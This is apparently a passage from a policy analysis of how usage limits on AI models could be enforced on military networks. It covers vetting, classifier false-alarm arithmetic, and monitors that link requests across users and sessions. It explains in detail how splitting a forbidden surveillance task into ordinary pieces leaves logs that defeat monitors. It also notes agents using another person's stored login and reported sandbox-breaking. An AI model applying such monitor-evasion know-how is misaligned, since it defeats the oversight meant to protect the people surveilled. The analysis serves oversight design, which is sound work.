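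An attacker can't so easily produce a company registration, a background check and a record of past work, so developers have begun to settle much of the ambiguity by checking who is asking. Anthropic's releases of November 9, 2026 are a clear example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

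The safeguards on the open version also block harmless work. When the earlier Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic expected its filters to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and warned that some of the blocked requests would be innocent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. If both statements hold for comparable traffic, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

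Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a three-level scheme that applicants go through for security work. The checks get stricter as the permitted work gets closer to an attack.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Most users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
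| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, after a review that involves the US government | 25 |

An in-house team that wants the middle level must name its leader, document its organisation's security programme and provide evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted report on an earlier test. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Some acts are forbidden at every level, including extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last of these rules depends on the user's purpose, but it applies only when the user states that purpose.

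OpenAI moved in the same direction in the spring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Individuals show government identification and, since September, have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. By August the company had added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its security programme, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Only a few approved customers could use it at first, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). The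 main difference from Anthropic's arrangement is that OpenAI offers a separate cyber model, while Anthropic releases one model under two sets of safeguards.

### When the customer has already passed

Vetting works by separating known users, such as a hospital's security staff, from strangers. The Pentagon would pass almost any identity check, and Anthropic's vetting scheme explicitly accepts government teams that test systems by attacking them. But on a network where every user has the same clearance, every exchange has the same credential, so vetting can't help a reviewer tell permitted exchanges from forbidden ones.

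An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because there is a higher risk that someone will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Even if Anthropic knows who such an applicant is, it may not know what the final customer will do.

The cyber schemes also establish whether a user has permission to access a particular system. OpenAI requires that requests concern systems or data that the user owns, operates or has explicit authority to test. A reviewer can compare the address of the system under test with the written permission. A military attack on a foreign network lacks the owner's permission but may still be a permitted use, since even Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Authority for such an attack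 comes from an order, which is not recorded in the log unless the platform makes users enter a reference to it.

Vetting could also help if the Pentagon vetted individual offices rather than the department as a whole. Anthropic advises organisations to keep each level of access in its own workspace and to give most employees none. A military platform could similarly reserve weapon design for the accounts of the laboratories and offices that do it. A detailed question about warheads from a payroll office would then be almost as unusual as one from a member of the public, so a classifier like the one Anthropic built with the NNSA would again be useful outside the reserved accounts.

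The same arrangement would probably achieve less with domestic surveillance. The reserved accounts would go to offices with a legitimate need to profile people, such as those that hunt for foreign spies, and these offices also have the data and tools to profile people they shouldn't.

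## How often an alarm would be right

When permitted exchanges greatly outnumber forbidden ones, nearly all of a classifier's alarms can be false, even if it recognises forbidden exchanges far better than chance.

Suppose a military platform handles a million exchanges a day, and ten of them belong to a forbidden use. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of forbidden exchanges flags 9.5 of those ten on an average day. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of permitted exchanges, it raises about 5,000 false alarms. The reviewer therefore receives about 5,010 alarms a day, of which about 0.2 per cent are right.

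The share of all exchanges that belong to a forbidden use is the *base rate*, here ten in a million. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numbers matter to very different degrees, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Right alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
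|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Detection rate of 100% instead of 95% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| False alarm rate of 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 forbidden exchanges a day instead of 10 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |

Catching every forbidden exchange would barely raise the share of correct alarms, because the classifier was missing only one every two days. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more, but for half the alarms to be right at the original base rate, the classifier could flag only about one permitted exchange in 105,000. The real base rate on military networks is not public, and it would change with the wording of the limit.

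An alarm that is right 0.2 per cent of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance that a given exchange was forbidden from one in 100,000 to about one in 527. That would justify a second look but not an accusation. At five minutes each, reviewing 5,010 alarms would take 52 people an eight-hour day. A platform with 20,000 exchanges a day would raise only about 100 alarms a day, which a small team could read, but the share that were right would be just as low.

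Small errors in measuring the false alarm rate can also change the workload considerably. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models used as classifiers, gives the example of an email filter with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, which sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, they get 750. A test on equal numbers of good and bad messages would hardly show the difference.

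### What commercial classifiers achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the classifiers that stop the public from getting help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that ran on real traffic to Claude for a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often its misuse monitor caught harmful cases in a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and reported an outside test of the model and its safeguards together by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

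| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical weapons | Over 95% of attempts to trick the model | Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Cunningham and colleagues, weapons of mass destruction | No rate; one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts | At most about 0.05% of real traffic |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | No figure given alongside |
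| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% in biology | 4.7% in biology |

The classifier flagged 0.05 per cent of all queries, rightly or wrongly, so its false alarm rate can hardly be higher than that. This is a tenth of the rate in the opening example. If a classifier had the same false alarm rate on the military platform and still caught 95 per cent of forbidden exchanges, it would raise about 510 alarms a day, and roughly one in 54 would be right.

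Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation their system needs by checking in two stages. A simple program monitors the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to a classifier that uses more computation, and the system then combines the two scores. A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two such classifiers each catch 95 per cent of forbidden exchanges and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of permitted ones, as in the opening example. Requiring both to flag an exchange would leave nine correct alarms and 25 false ones, so more than a quarter of the alarms would be right.

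Adding a second check is probably the best technical answer to the base-rate problem, but it must make different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their two stages were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers. If permitted and forbidden requests read the same, a second classifier won't help, but a check against another record, such as a register of court orders, still could.

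SecureBio's test is useful because it measured both kinds of error and because SecureBio had also tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol refused 66.2 per cent of the requests it should have refused and 1 per cent of the benign ones. Astra refused more of both. The ratio of the first rate to the second measures how strongly a refusal indicates that a request was harmful. It fell from about 66 for Sol to about 18 for Astra, so although Astra catches more misuse, each of its refusals is weaker evidence of harm.

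A company protecting the public may reasonably accept that trade-off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company made a similar one when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because a biological weapon could do so much damage. A user whose harmless question triggered the classifier got an answer from a less capable model, which is annoying but does little harm. A false alarm does much more harm if it interrupts a military operation or leads a vendor to accuse an office of spying on Americans.

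### Why these rates may not hold on classified networks

Error rates depend heavily on who is asking. Anthropic expected fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions to trigger its classifiers on average, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from one outside tester, Vals AI. In another test, which set long tasks for AI agents, the model refused about 35 per cent of the tasks.

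An intelligence office also sends specialised requests. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations that contains few requests to summarise intercepted messages. *ConformalGuard* gives a method for choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms below a target, but the guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the sample used to set the threshold. A vendor would need a sample from the classified network, and a new one whenever the work changed.

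Measuring the detection rate would be harder still, because it requires examples of violations. OpenAI built its GPT-5.6 test from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and artificial examples of behaviour the investigators had not seen. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the labels. No comparable collection of confirmed violations by military offices is public, and one may not exist.

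Engineers could write artificial examples, but they would have to decide how a forbidden travel summary differs from a permitted one. If they give the forbidden examples words that reveal the purpose, the classifier will learn those words and score well on a test that contains them. Without such words, it will have nothing to learn. Developers already face a milder version of this problem in cybersecurity, where Anthropic chose to block attack work on Fable 5 until it could better control who had access.

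Commercial developers can also correct their mistakes quickly. Two months after launch, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Users' complaints also help developers make such corrections. But on a classified network, an analyst whose lawful request was blocked might not be able to show it to vendor staff who lack a clearance, and the engineer writing the new training examples might need a clearance too.

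The shortage of cleared people also limits how many alarms can be checked. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, it did not say how many cleared staff would monitor the system. Twelve of them, spending five minutes on each alarm, could check 1,152 in an eight-hour day. To stay within that limit, the operator of the million-exchange platform would have to check only a sample of alarms or raise the classifier's threshold, which would lower the detection rate.

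### Whether volume exposes mass surveillance

Mass surveillance could easily involve thousands of forbidden exchanges a day rather than ten. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI safety researcher, relied on this difference when he defended his company's Pentagon deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He accepted that no set of safeguards is perfect, but argued that because the surveillance is on a mass scale, "it does not need to be perfect to prevent it". In the discussion that followed, he explained that an office would have to trick the safeguards repeatedly without anyone noticing.

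This argument is right that a large surveillance programme will almost certainly set off an alarm. Suppose the programme sends 10,000 exchanges and the classifier has only a one in 1,000 chance of flagging each. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. But permitted offices set off alarms too, and a reviewer who receives 5,000 alarms a day will not learn much from one more.

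A critic in the same discussion worried less about users tricking the safeguards than about mass surveillance, which might be indistinguishable from innocent use. Without the surrounding context, each exchange could look like ordinary data analysis and be objectionable only in aggregate, so an office doing this would not need to trick the safeguards. Barak partly agreed, saying that surveillance would need different methods from biology and cybersecurity, and that he was glad OpenAI was not yet working with the intelligence agencies, whose permitted and forbidden work might be harder to tell apart.

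They disagree mainly about how much more often the classifier flags the programme's exchanges than permitted ones. Suppose it flags 1 per cent of permitted exchanges and 2 per cent of the programme's. This difference is nearly useless for judging a single exchange. But over 10,000 exchanges, an ordinary office will collect about 100 flags and an office running the programme about 200.

Whether 200 flags are suspicious depends on how much the count varies among permitted offices. If every permitted office has the same 1 per cent rate and the classifier's errors are independent, only chance makes the offices' counts differ. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is then the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about ten flags. The surplus of 100 is ten standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce. On these assumptions Barak is right, and even a very weak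 classifier would expose the programme.

But offices do different work, so their rates will differ. Suppose the rates of permitted offices vary around 1 per cent with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On 10,000 exchanges that alone amounts to 50 flags. If n is the number of exchanges, p the average rate for permitted offices, q the rate for the programme and s the spread of rates between permitted offices, then

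surplus in standard deviations = n(q − p) ÷ √(n × p(1 − p) + n² × s²)

The result is now about two instead of ten. If the flag counts follow a bell curve, about 25 in every 1,000 innocent offices will get at least as many flags as the programme gets on average.

More data would not help much. With a million exchanges from each office instead of 10,000, the surplus rises only from 1.96 standard deviations to 2.00, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the real differences between offices. The surplus cannot exceed (q − p) ÷ s standard deviations, however many exchanges the reviewer collects.

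Statisticians encountered this problem when they asked whether death rates could have revealed that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, was murdering his patients. Death rates varied between practices far more than chance would explain, so a test that assumed only chance variation would have flagged many innocent doctors.

Even so, counting flags by office is better than checking them one by one. Suppose there are 1,000 permitted offices and one that runs the forbidden programme, and the reviewer investigates every office with at least 200 flags. About 25 permitted offices will reach that threshold, and the forbidden one will reach it about half the time. Each office investigated therefore has roughly a 2 per cent chance of being the forbidden one, ten times the share of correct alarms in the opening example. More importantly, the reviewer has about 25 offices to visit instead of 5,000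 exchanges to read, and can ask each office where its lists of names came from and what authority it had to use them.

The reviewer could shorten the list by comparing offices that do similar work. If the rates within such a group varied by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same surplus would be about seven standard deviations. But where offices' permitted work closely resembles the programme, the classifier may flag the two at similar rates, which would shrink the surplus too. Comparing an office with its own past would help reveal a sudden change, but a lawful new mission could also cause one.

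An office could also mix the programme with other work. If only 1,000 of its 10,000 exchanges belonged to the programme, the expected surplus would be ten flags. That would be one standard deviation if all permitted offices had identical rates, and less if their rates varied. Templates also make the counts for innocent offices spread more widely. When an office sends the same wording thousands of times, the classifier's errors are not independent, and it may flag nearly all of those exchanges or nearly none.

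If the classifier flags the programme's exchanges no more often than permitted ones, the expected surplus is zero, whether the office sends 10,000 exchanges or ten million. In the critic's case, where the texts are indistinguishable, a better classifier of the same text would not change this.

Nobody has published the figures that would show which case is closer to the truth. A vendor with access could measure p and s from ordinary military traffic without needing to find any violations. To estimate q, it could have a test team run a mock surveillance programme on invented people, using the platform's normal tools and templates, and see how often the classifier flagged it. Barak called for evaluations of this risk and thought they could be built, given enough time.

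The number of requests, or of people they cover, might reveal a programme that the flags miss, but using that evidence requires knowing which exchanges belong to the same programme.

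## When a forbidden task is divided into ordinary ones

Large organisations, and the military especially, divide their work. One office translates, another matches names and a third draws maps, and each may use a language model without knowing what the others use it for. A forbidden product may then exist only once somebody combines the results. A reviewer could read every exchange that went into it and find none that breaks a usage limit. To judge the task as a whole, the reviewer needs *linkage*, the ability to tell which exchanges serve the same task.

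### Four ordinary jobs

People who divide work like this may not be trying to hide anything. Suppose a military command in the United States fears attacks on its bases and wants to know who has been posting hostile messages about the bases. It sends the posts, and records about the people who wrote them, to four teams that existed long before the project.

| Team | Job description | What it receives | Its other customers |
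|---|---|---|---|
| Language centre | Translate posts into English within a day | Text and a record number | Analysts who follow foreign militias |
| Data contractor | Decide whether two records describe the same person | Names, birth dates and record numbers | Payroll, military hospitals |
| Mapping team | Turn addresses and phone coordinates into map layers | Locations and record numbers | Flood relief, base construction |
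| Reporting cell | Summarise each record in under 100 words | Text and a record number | Nearly every office |

When the results come back, a small database program joins them by record number. This gives the command a map of 40,000 people, most of them Americans, showing where each one lives and what each has written. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would cover that map. But it is hard to say which exchange broke the ban, because without the joining program they would have produced only four folders of routine work.

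Each team sees only a little of the task. The mapping team might notice that its points fall on houses in Ohio, but the same is true when it plans flood relief. The translators read angry posts but don't learn where the writers live. The step that joins the posts to the houses doesn't appear in any exchange with a language model, because a database can match the record numbers without one.

Perhaps nobody decided to watch 40,000 Americans. The commander asked for warning of attacks, and the teams did their jobs. OpenAI's published contract language prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that no one breached it.

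A coordinating software agent may also divide a task among other agents, giving each only the text its piece requires. This is usually easier to review than the same division among offices, because someone has to give the coordinating agent the whole task, and its inputs include that instruction. A commander who divides the work by telephone leaves no such record on the platform.

### Secrets, searches and statistics

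The rules on official secrets already cover combinations of documents. A ship's food orders, its crew's leave dates and a port's berth bookings might each be unclassified, but together they could reveal when the ship will sail. Under NASA's regulation, *§ 1203.302*, a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that deserves secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the same rule from a 2003 executive order. It also reports that the Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation when updating their guides, because its networks carry and store so much data.

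The military therefore already accepts, for its own secrets, that a compilation can need stricter treatment than the items in it. The Pentagon could hardly object in principle to a usage limit that worked the same way. But an official applying the compilation rule usually has the assembled document, or can predict which combinations will matter and list them in a guide. A reviewer reading exchanges sees only the separate items and may never see the document.

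One objection to the compilation rule is that if a combination of items reveals a secret, one of them probably reveals most of it and should have been classified from the start. The same reasoning suggests restricting the most revealing step of a surveillance task. For instance, a platform might leave translation unrestricted but require a justification whenever someone matches names against purchased records.

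American courts have faced a similar question about police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and judges traditionally looked at each step of an investigation separately. Under the *mosaic theory*, judges consider the steps together. For example, police might need a warrant to track a car for three months, even if they need none to track it for three minutes (Tokson, 2020, *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*).

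Five Supreme Court justices moved towards this view in 2012, in a case about a GPS tracker. In *Carpenter*, a 2018 case about phone location records, the Court treated seven days of records, taken together, as a search. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes the confusion that followed over how far the theory applies. Lower courts have split over whether to accept it.

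The mosaic theory gives a good reason to judge steps together rather than one at a time, but it doesn't settle which steps to group. A court has some help, since the prosecution's file shows what the police gathered about one defendant. The reviewer of a military log starts with a very large number of exchanges about different people and has to find the four teams whose work belongs together.

Computer scientists defined this problem most exactly when they studied databases, such as a census, that answer questions about groups but protect individuals. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton pointed out that a user might work out a protected fact from the answers to a series of permitted questions. They wanted to ensure that no sequence of questions would let a user deduce exact information about any individual.

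Two totals can reveal a figure that a database is meant to withhold. Suppose the database will give the total sick leave of any group in an office of 12 people, but never one person's figure. All 12 together took 61 days, and the 11 who are under 60 took 40. The only employee aged 60 or over must therefore have taken 21 days.

A program can prevent this by *query auditing*, which means checking each new question against the ones it has already answered. It writes every total as a row with a one for each person included and a zero for each person left out. Here the second row subtracted from the first leaves a single one:

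(1, 1, …, 1, 1) − (1, 1, …, 1, 0) = (0, 0, …, 0, 1)

If the answered rows can be multiplied by numbers and added or subtracted to leave a row with a single 1, somebody can calculate the figure for the person that 1 represents. The program refuses any question that would make this possible.

Someone must still decide whose questions the program checks together. If Alice asks for the first total and Bob asks for the second, a program that audits each user separately will answer both, and they can do the subtraction together. Auditing all users together would stop them, but the program would then refuse Bob even if he had never met Alice. It would also become very restrictive. For an office of 12, it could never answer more than 11 totals that can't be calculated from one another, because a twelfth such total would reveal everyone's sick leave.

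A reviewer of language model exchanges faces the same problem as Alice and Bob, but without arithmetic to help. No formula shows when a translation, a name match, a map and a summary add up to surveillance, so even after finding the pieces, the reviewer has to judge what they amount to.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the command's four teams finish their work. In one case, the joining program then runs and produces the map. In the other, a lawyer at the command objects before it runs, and the results stay in four separate folders. The teams sent the same inputs and received the same outputs at the same times in both cases, so the logs are identical and a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the map was made.

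Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for language model services in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They consider a task split across several groups of exchanges that the service can't connect. No group contains the whole task, and the answers are combined outside the service. The service's record can then be the same whether or not one party collects all the answers.

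The proof goes through the record one request at a time. The two worlds differ only in who holds the answers afterwards, so a monitor sees the same first request in both and makes the same decision. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the next decision is too, and this continues to the end of the record. The argument also applies to a monitor that makes some decisions at random, since the same random numbers would lead it to the same decisions in both worlds.

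Summaries, comparisons of wording or a second model's opinion would not help, because the monitor would calculate them all from the same record.

The effect on a reviewer's judgement follows from Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of a join after reading the log = odds before × (chance of this log if there was a join ÷ chance of this log if there was none)

In the lawyer's case, the fraction is one. If a join follows one in 20 such projects, the reviewer should still put the chance of a join at one in 20 after reading every word.

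Many real logs will be more informative than that. Teams serving the same project may send requests in the same week or use the same record numbers, and Sun and colleagues allow their monitor to use any such clue. If these patterns appear more often in projects that end in a join, the fraction rises above one and the log becomes evidence of a join. The proof doesn't establish how often the uninformative case arises on a military network, and nobody has published data that would show this.

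A monitor that can't tell the two worlds apart could still prevent the map by refusing one of the steps the map requires, but it would also refuse other customers who need that step. Suppose the command sends each team one batch of records, while other customers send 900 batches for translation, 500 for summaries, 400 for mapping and 30 for name matching. If the monitor can't pick out the command's batches, it can stop the map for certain by refusing all name matching. That would block 30 ordinary batches, compared with 900 if it refused all translation.

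It could also refuse all name matching with a probability of one half. That would stop the map half the time and cost 15 ordinary batches on average. For a task that somebody attempts once, Sun and colleagues show that no monitor can do better than this:

lowest possible chance that the task succeeds = 1 − B ÷ D

Here D is the number of ordinary requests for the least-used step, and B is the average number of ordinary requests the monitor refuses, up to D. In tests on software tasks, every monitor either failed to stop the divided tasks reliably or refused too many ordinary requests.

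A military platform could hold each name-matching batch until the customer explains where the names came from, which would be less disruptive than refusing the work. The reviewer would then have 31 explanations to check, including one from the command.

Sun and colleagues' finding should be applied to a military network with care, because they study a service whose users may be strangers and whose monitor must decide before releasing each answer. The Pentagon knows its users, but knowing that one is a translator in Texas and another a mapper in Virginia doesn't reveal where their results went, so permitted and forbidden work could still leave identical logs. A military reviewer's main advantage over that monitor is time, since the reviewer can visit the command a month later and ask to see the folders.

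Sun and colleagues list other solutions, all of which add information or limit what people can combine. A service might obtain trusted records of who received an answer or what happened afterwards, restrict tools, or control the release of outputs. A military platform could, for example, record which programs later open a stored result, or release the mapping team's output only to the project that ordered it.

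Large joins are also harder to hide than small ones. An officer can read a translation, look at a map later and connect the two in his head, which would be enough for a file on one man, but nobody can do that for 40,000 people. A surveillance project of that size almost certainly needs a program, a stored table and a column that the separate results share, and an inspector with access to the command's systems could look for them.

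### Monitors that read whole histories

A monitor can do far better once it knows which exchanges belong together. In the setting that Sun and colleagues analyse, an ideal monitor that knew who was combining the answers could stop every forbidden task by refusing only its last piece, without refusing any ordinary requests. It would read the same text as before, and the links between exchanges would be its only new information.

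Working monitors gain less from linking requests, but the gain is substantial. Three studies measured it, each linking requests in a different way. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared a monitor that read one message at a time with one that read the whole conversation so far. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, added up what each user had obtained across separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, grouped similar requests from different accounts.

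| Study | What the monitor links | Caught without the link | Caught with it | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Messages in one conversation | 78.4% | 95.6% | No more than 10% |
| Isak and Dressman | Sessions of one user | 44.6% | 75.0% | Roughly 2% without the link, 4% with it |
| Brown and colleagues | Similar requests from different accounts | 55% | 65.8% | 1.47% |

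The rates can't be compared across rows, because each team used its own tasks and definition of a catch. Within each row, linking found more of the forbidden work.

Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task had three to thirteen requests. A language model wrote the assistant's side of every conversation and simulated its tool results. The monitor gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A false alarm rate of 10 per cent would be far too high for routine use on a busy network, given the earlier arithmetic on rare misuse.

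The team wanted the first flag to come after the first harmful step but before the task was complete. The monitor that read everything did this in only 17 per cent of the harmful tasks, even at its best setting for this purpose. Nearly all the errors were early flags, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. Another design picked out the relevant passages from the history and judged only those. It caught almost as many tasks, 93.2 per cent, and placed about half of its first flags correctly.

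Early flags would matter more to a vendor that blocks requests than to a reviewer who reads the log afterwards. A lawful file on a foreign militia also begins with translation and name matching. If a monitor flagged these steps before the lawful file could be told apart from a forbidden one, it would interrupt much permitted intelligence work.

Isak and Dressman had experts list the components needed for each kind of harmful task. A language model checked every session against the list and recorded which components the user had obtained. The monitor combined these records across each user's sessions and flagged anyone who had obtained enough components of any one task. The published scores imply that about 95 per cent of flagged users were genuine cases. If half the test cases were harmful, as the description of a balanced test suggests, the false alarm rate was roughly 4 per cent.

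Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. A simpler design that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history caught 72 per cent of the harmful cases, three percentage points fewer than the inventory.

An inventory of a forbidden task's components would probably work less well in an intelligence office. The harmless test cases came partly from ordinary chatbot conversations, in which few people ask for all the components of such a task. An intelligence analyst might do the listed translation, name matching, mapping and summarising in a normal week. The inventory would have to include rarer steps, such as matching Americans against purchased location data, and even these could be lawful.

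Brown and colleagues' monitor scored each request for suspicion and grouped it with similar earlier requests, without relying on accounts. When a group contained enough suspicious material, a language model analysed the requests together to classify whether they formed one campaign. This step was rarely needed, so about 99 per cent of the traffic had negligible delay.

The figures in the table come from tests with 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one. With only ten ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of campaigns, at false alarm rates of 2 to 3 per cent, while a monitor without grouping caught 75 per cent at a similar false alarm rate. The team found that the advantage of grouping shrinks as ordinary traffic grows very large. Forbidden work on a military network could easily be much rarer than one conversation in 100.

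Grouping by similarity also suits some tasks better than others. The requests for the cybersecurity tasks in this study contained related details. But a request to translate an angry post has little in common with a request to plot coordinates, so a monitor that compared wording would probably put the command's four teams in four different groups. Shared record numbers or names would be a better way to link surveillance requests.

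Investigators have used links between accounts. When OpenAI banned the "Peer Review" accounts as a cluster, it connected their sales pitches for a surveillance tool with requests that many innocent people also make, to analyse documents and research political figures.

Even the assembled task may be lawful for a military customer. A reviewer who linked the four teams would find that they had made a map of 40,000 people, but would still need to learn who those people were and what authority the command had.

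### What helps and hinders linkage on military networks

Military networks have a clear advantage over public chatbots, because users normally log in with credentials issued to one identified person and can't easily get a second official identity. Isak and Dressman's assumption of one account per user is therefore much safer on a military network than on the open internet, where a person can open several accounts.

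Knowing only who each user is still leaves an enormous search. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Two million people form about two trillion possible pairs, and a project may involve four teams rather than two people. A reviewer can't test every combination and needs some clue about where to begin.

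One person's work may also be spread across several vendors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok had arrived on the Pentagon's platform. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that they joined Google's Gemini there. An analyst might translate with Gemini, match names with ChatGPT and write summaries with Grok because she prefers them for those jobs. A reviewer at any one vendor would see a third of her task. OpenAI likewise wrote in February 2026 that hostile users seldom limit their activity to one platform. The Pentagon could link all three parts of the analyst's task if the portal kept a common log.

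Shared service accounts can remove the user's identity before a request reaches the model. Many organisations put a *gateway* between their staff and a cloud service, a program that checks who each person is and then sends everyone's requests under its own name. Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models from several companies, then records the gateway's role as the caller, according to AWS's *Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock*. All users then appear on the bill as one identity, according to an article on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site for cloud customers.

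Amazon was writing about allocating costs, but a reviewer with the same records would have the same difficulty. A thousand analysts would look like one user, and a monitor that tracked components by user would soon list every component under that one user. AWS suggests giving each team or application its own role, which would at least separate the mapping team from the language centre. To identify individual users, the reviewer would need the gateway's records as well as the cloud service's.

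Contractor platforms create this problem whenever they call a model on behalf of their users. As a remedy, OpenAI lets companies that build products on its commercial models label each request with a "safety identifier," a code that stands for one user without revealing a name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and warns that they do not carry over between sessions or between the company's interfaces. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon's contractors send anything similar.

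Even a correctly recorded login can point to the wrong person when an AI agent does the work. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share a long-term memory among several users. The memory often supplied another person's login details, but the agents seldom used them. In a deliberately difficult test, where the memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, seven agents used the wrong login in 80 to 94 per cent of runs. A reviewer who trusted the log would have attributed those actions to the login's owner, who had no part in them.

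That fault was easy to reduce. When the researchers wrote the owner's name before or inside each stored login, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to one. But most of the misuse returned when the name was wrong.

Even complete records of each user's activity would not reliably show which exchanges belong to the same task. An analyst may work on five projects in a day, so combining everything she does can make unrelated work look like one large operation. The command's map involved four teams, so combining each person's exchanges separately would never show the whole task. Grouping records by a project number shared across teams would work much better. The platform would have to attach the number itself, because users who entered it could make mistakes or choose a convenient one.

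Secrecy rules limit how far anyone can join the logs. The military keeps its most sensitive work in *compartments*, each open only to people approved for a particular programme, and some of its networks are not connected to one another. If the language centre and the mapping team work in different compartments, a reviewer cleared for only one is not allowed to read the other's exchanges. Under the compilation rule, a joined log might also need a higher classification than either original, because it could reveal relationships that neither reveals alone. The Pentagon could appoint a reviewer with access to every compartment involved. It could also let separate reviewers compare coded project numbers without exchanging the text, and send only the matches to someone cleared to read them all.

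## What a log must record, and what past audits found

Most facts that separate permitted from forbidden use, such as a project number, help a reviewer only if the platform recorded them during the work. An analyst who looked up forty people in March may not remember why in September. The platform's designers therefore have to decide in advance what it will keep.

### Five levels of record

The choices fall roughly into five levels. Each level in the table includes everything in the rows above it.

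| Level of record | Targeting | Surveillance of Americans | Weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traffic volumes: number, size and time of exchanges | Whether programs seem to be sending the requests, and how fast | Whether an office is running a very large job | Almost nothing |
| 2. Inputs and outputs | That somebody wanted sites ranked | That somebody wanted people profiled, and why, if the user wrote it down | The subject, often reliably |
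| 3. Supplied documents, tool calls and configuration | Which sites, and whether the list goes straight to a launcher | Where the data came from, how many people it covers and sometimes their citizenship | Which weapon the work is for, if the files name it |
| 4. User identity, stated purpose and legal authority | Whether the user claims to be running an exercise or an operation | Which office is asking, and whether it claims a court order that somebody can look up | Whether the user's office designs weapons |
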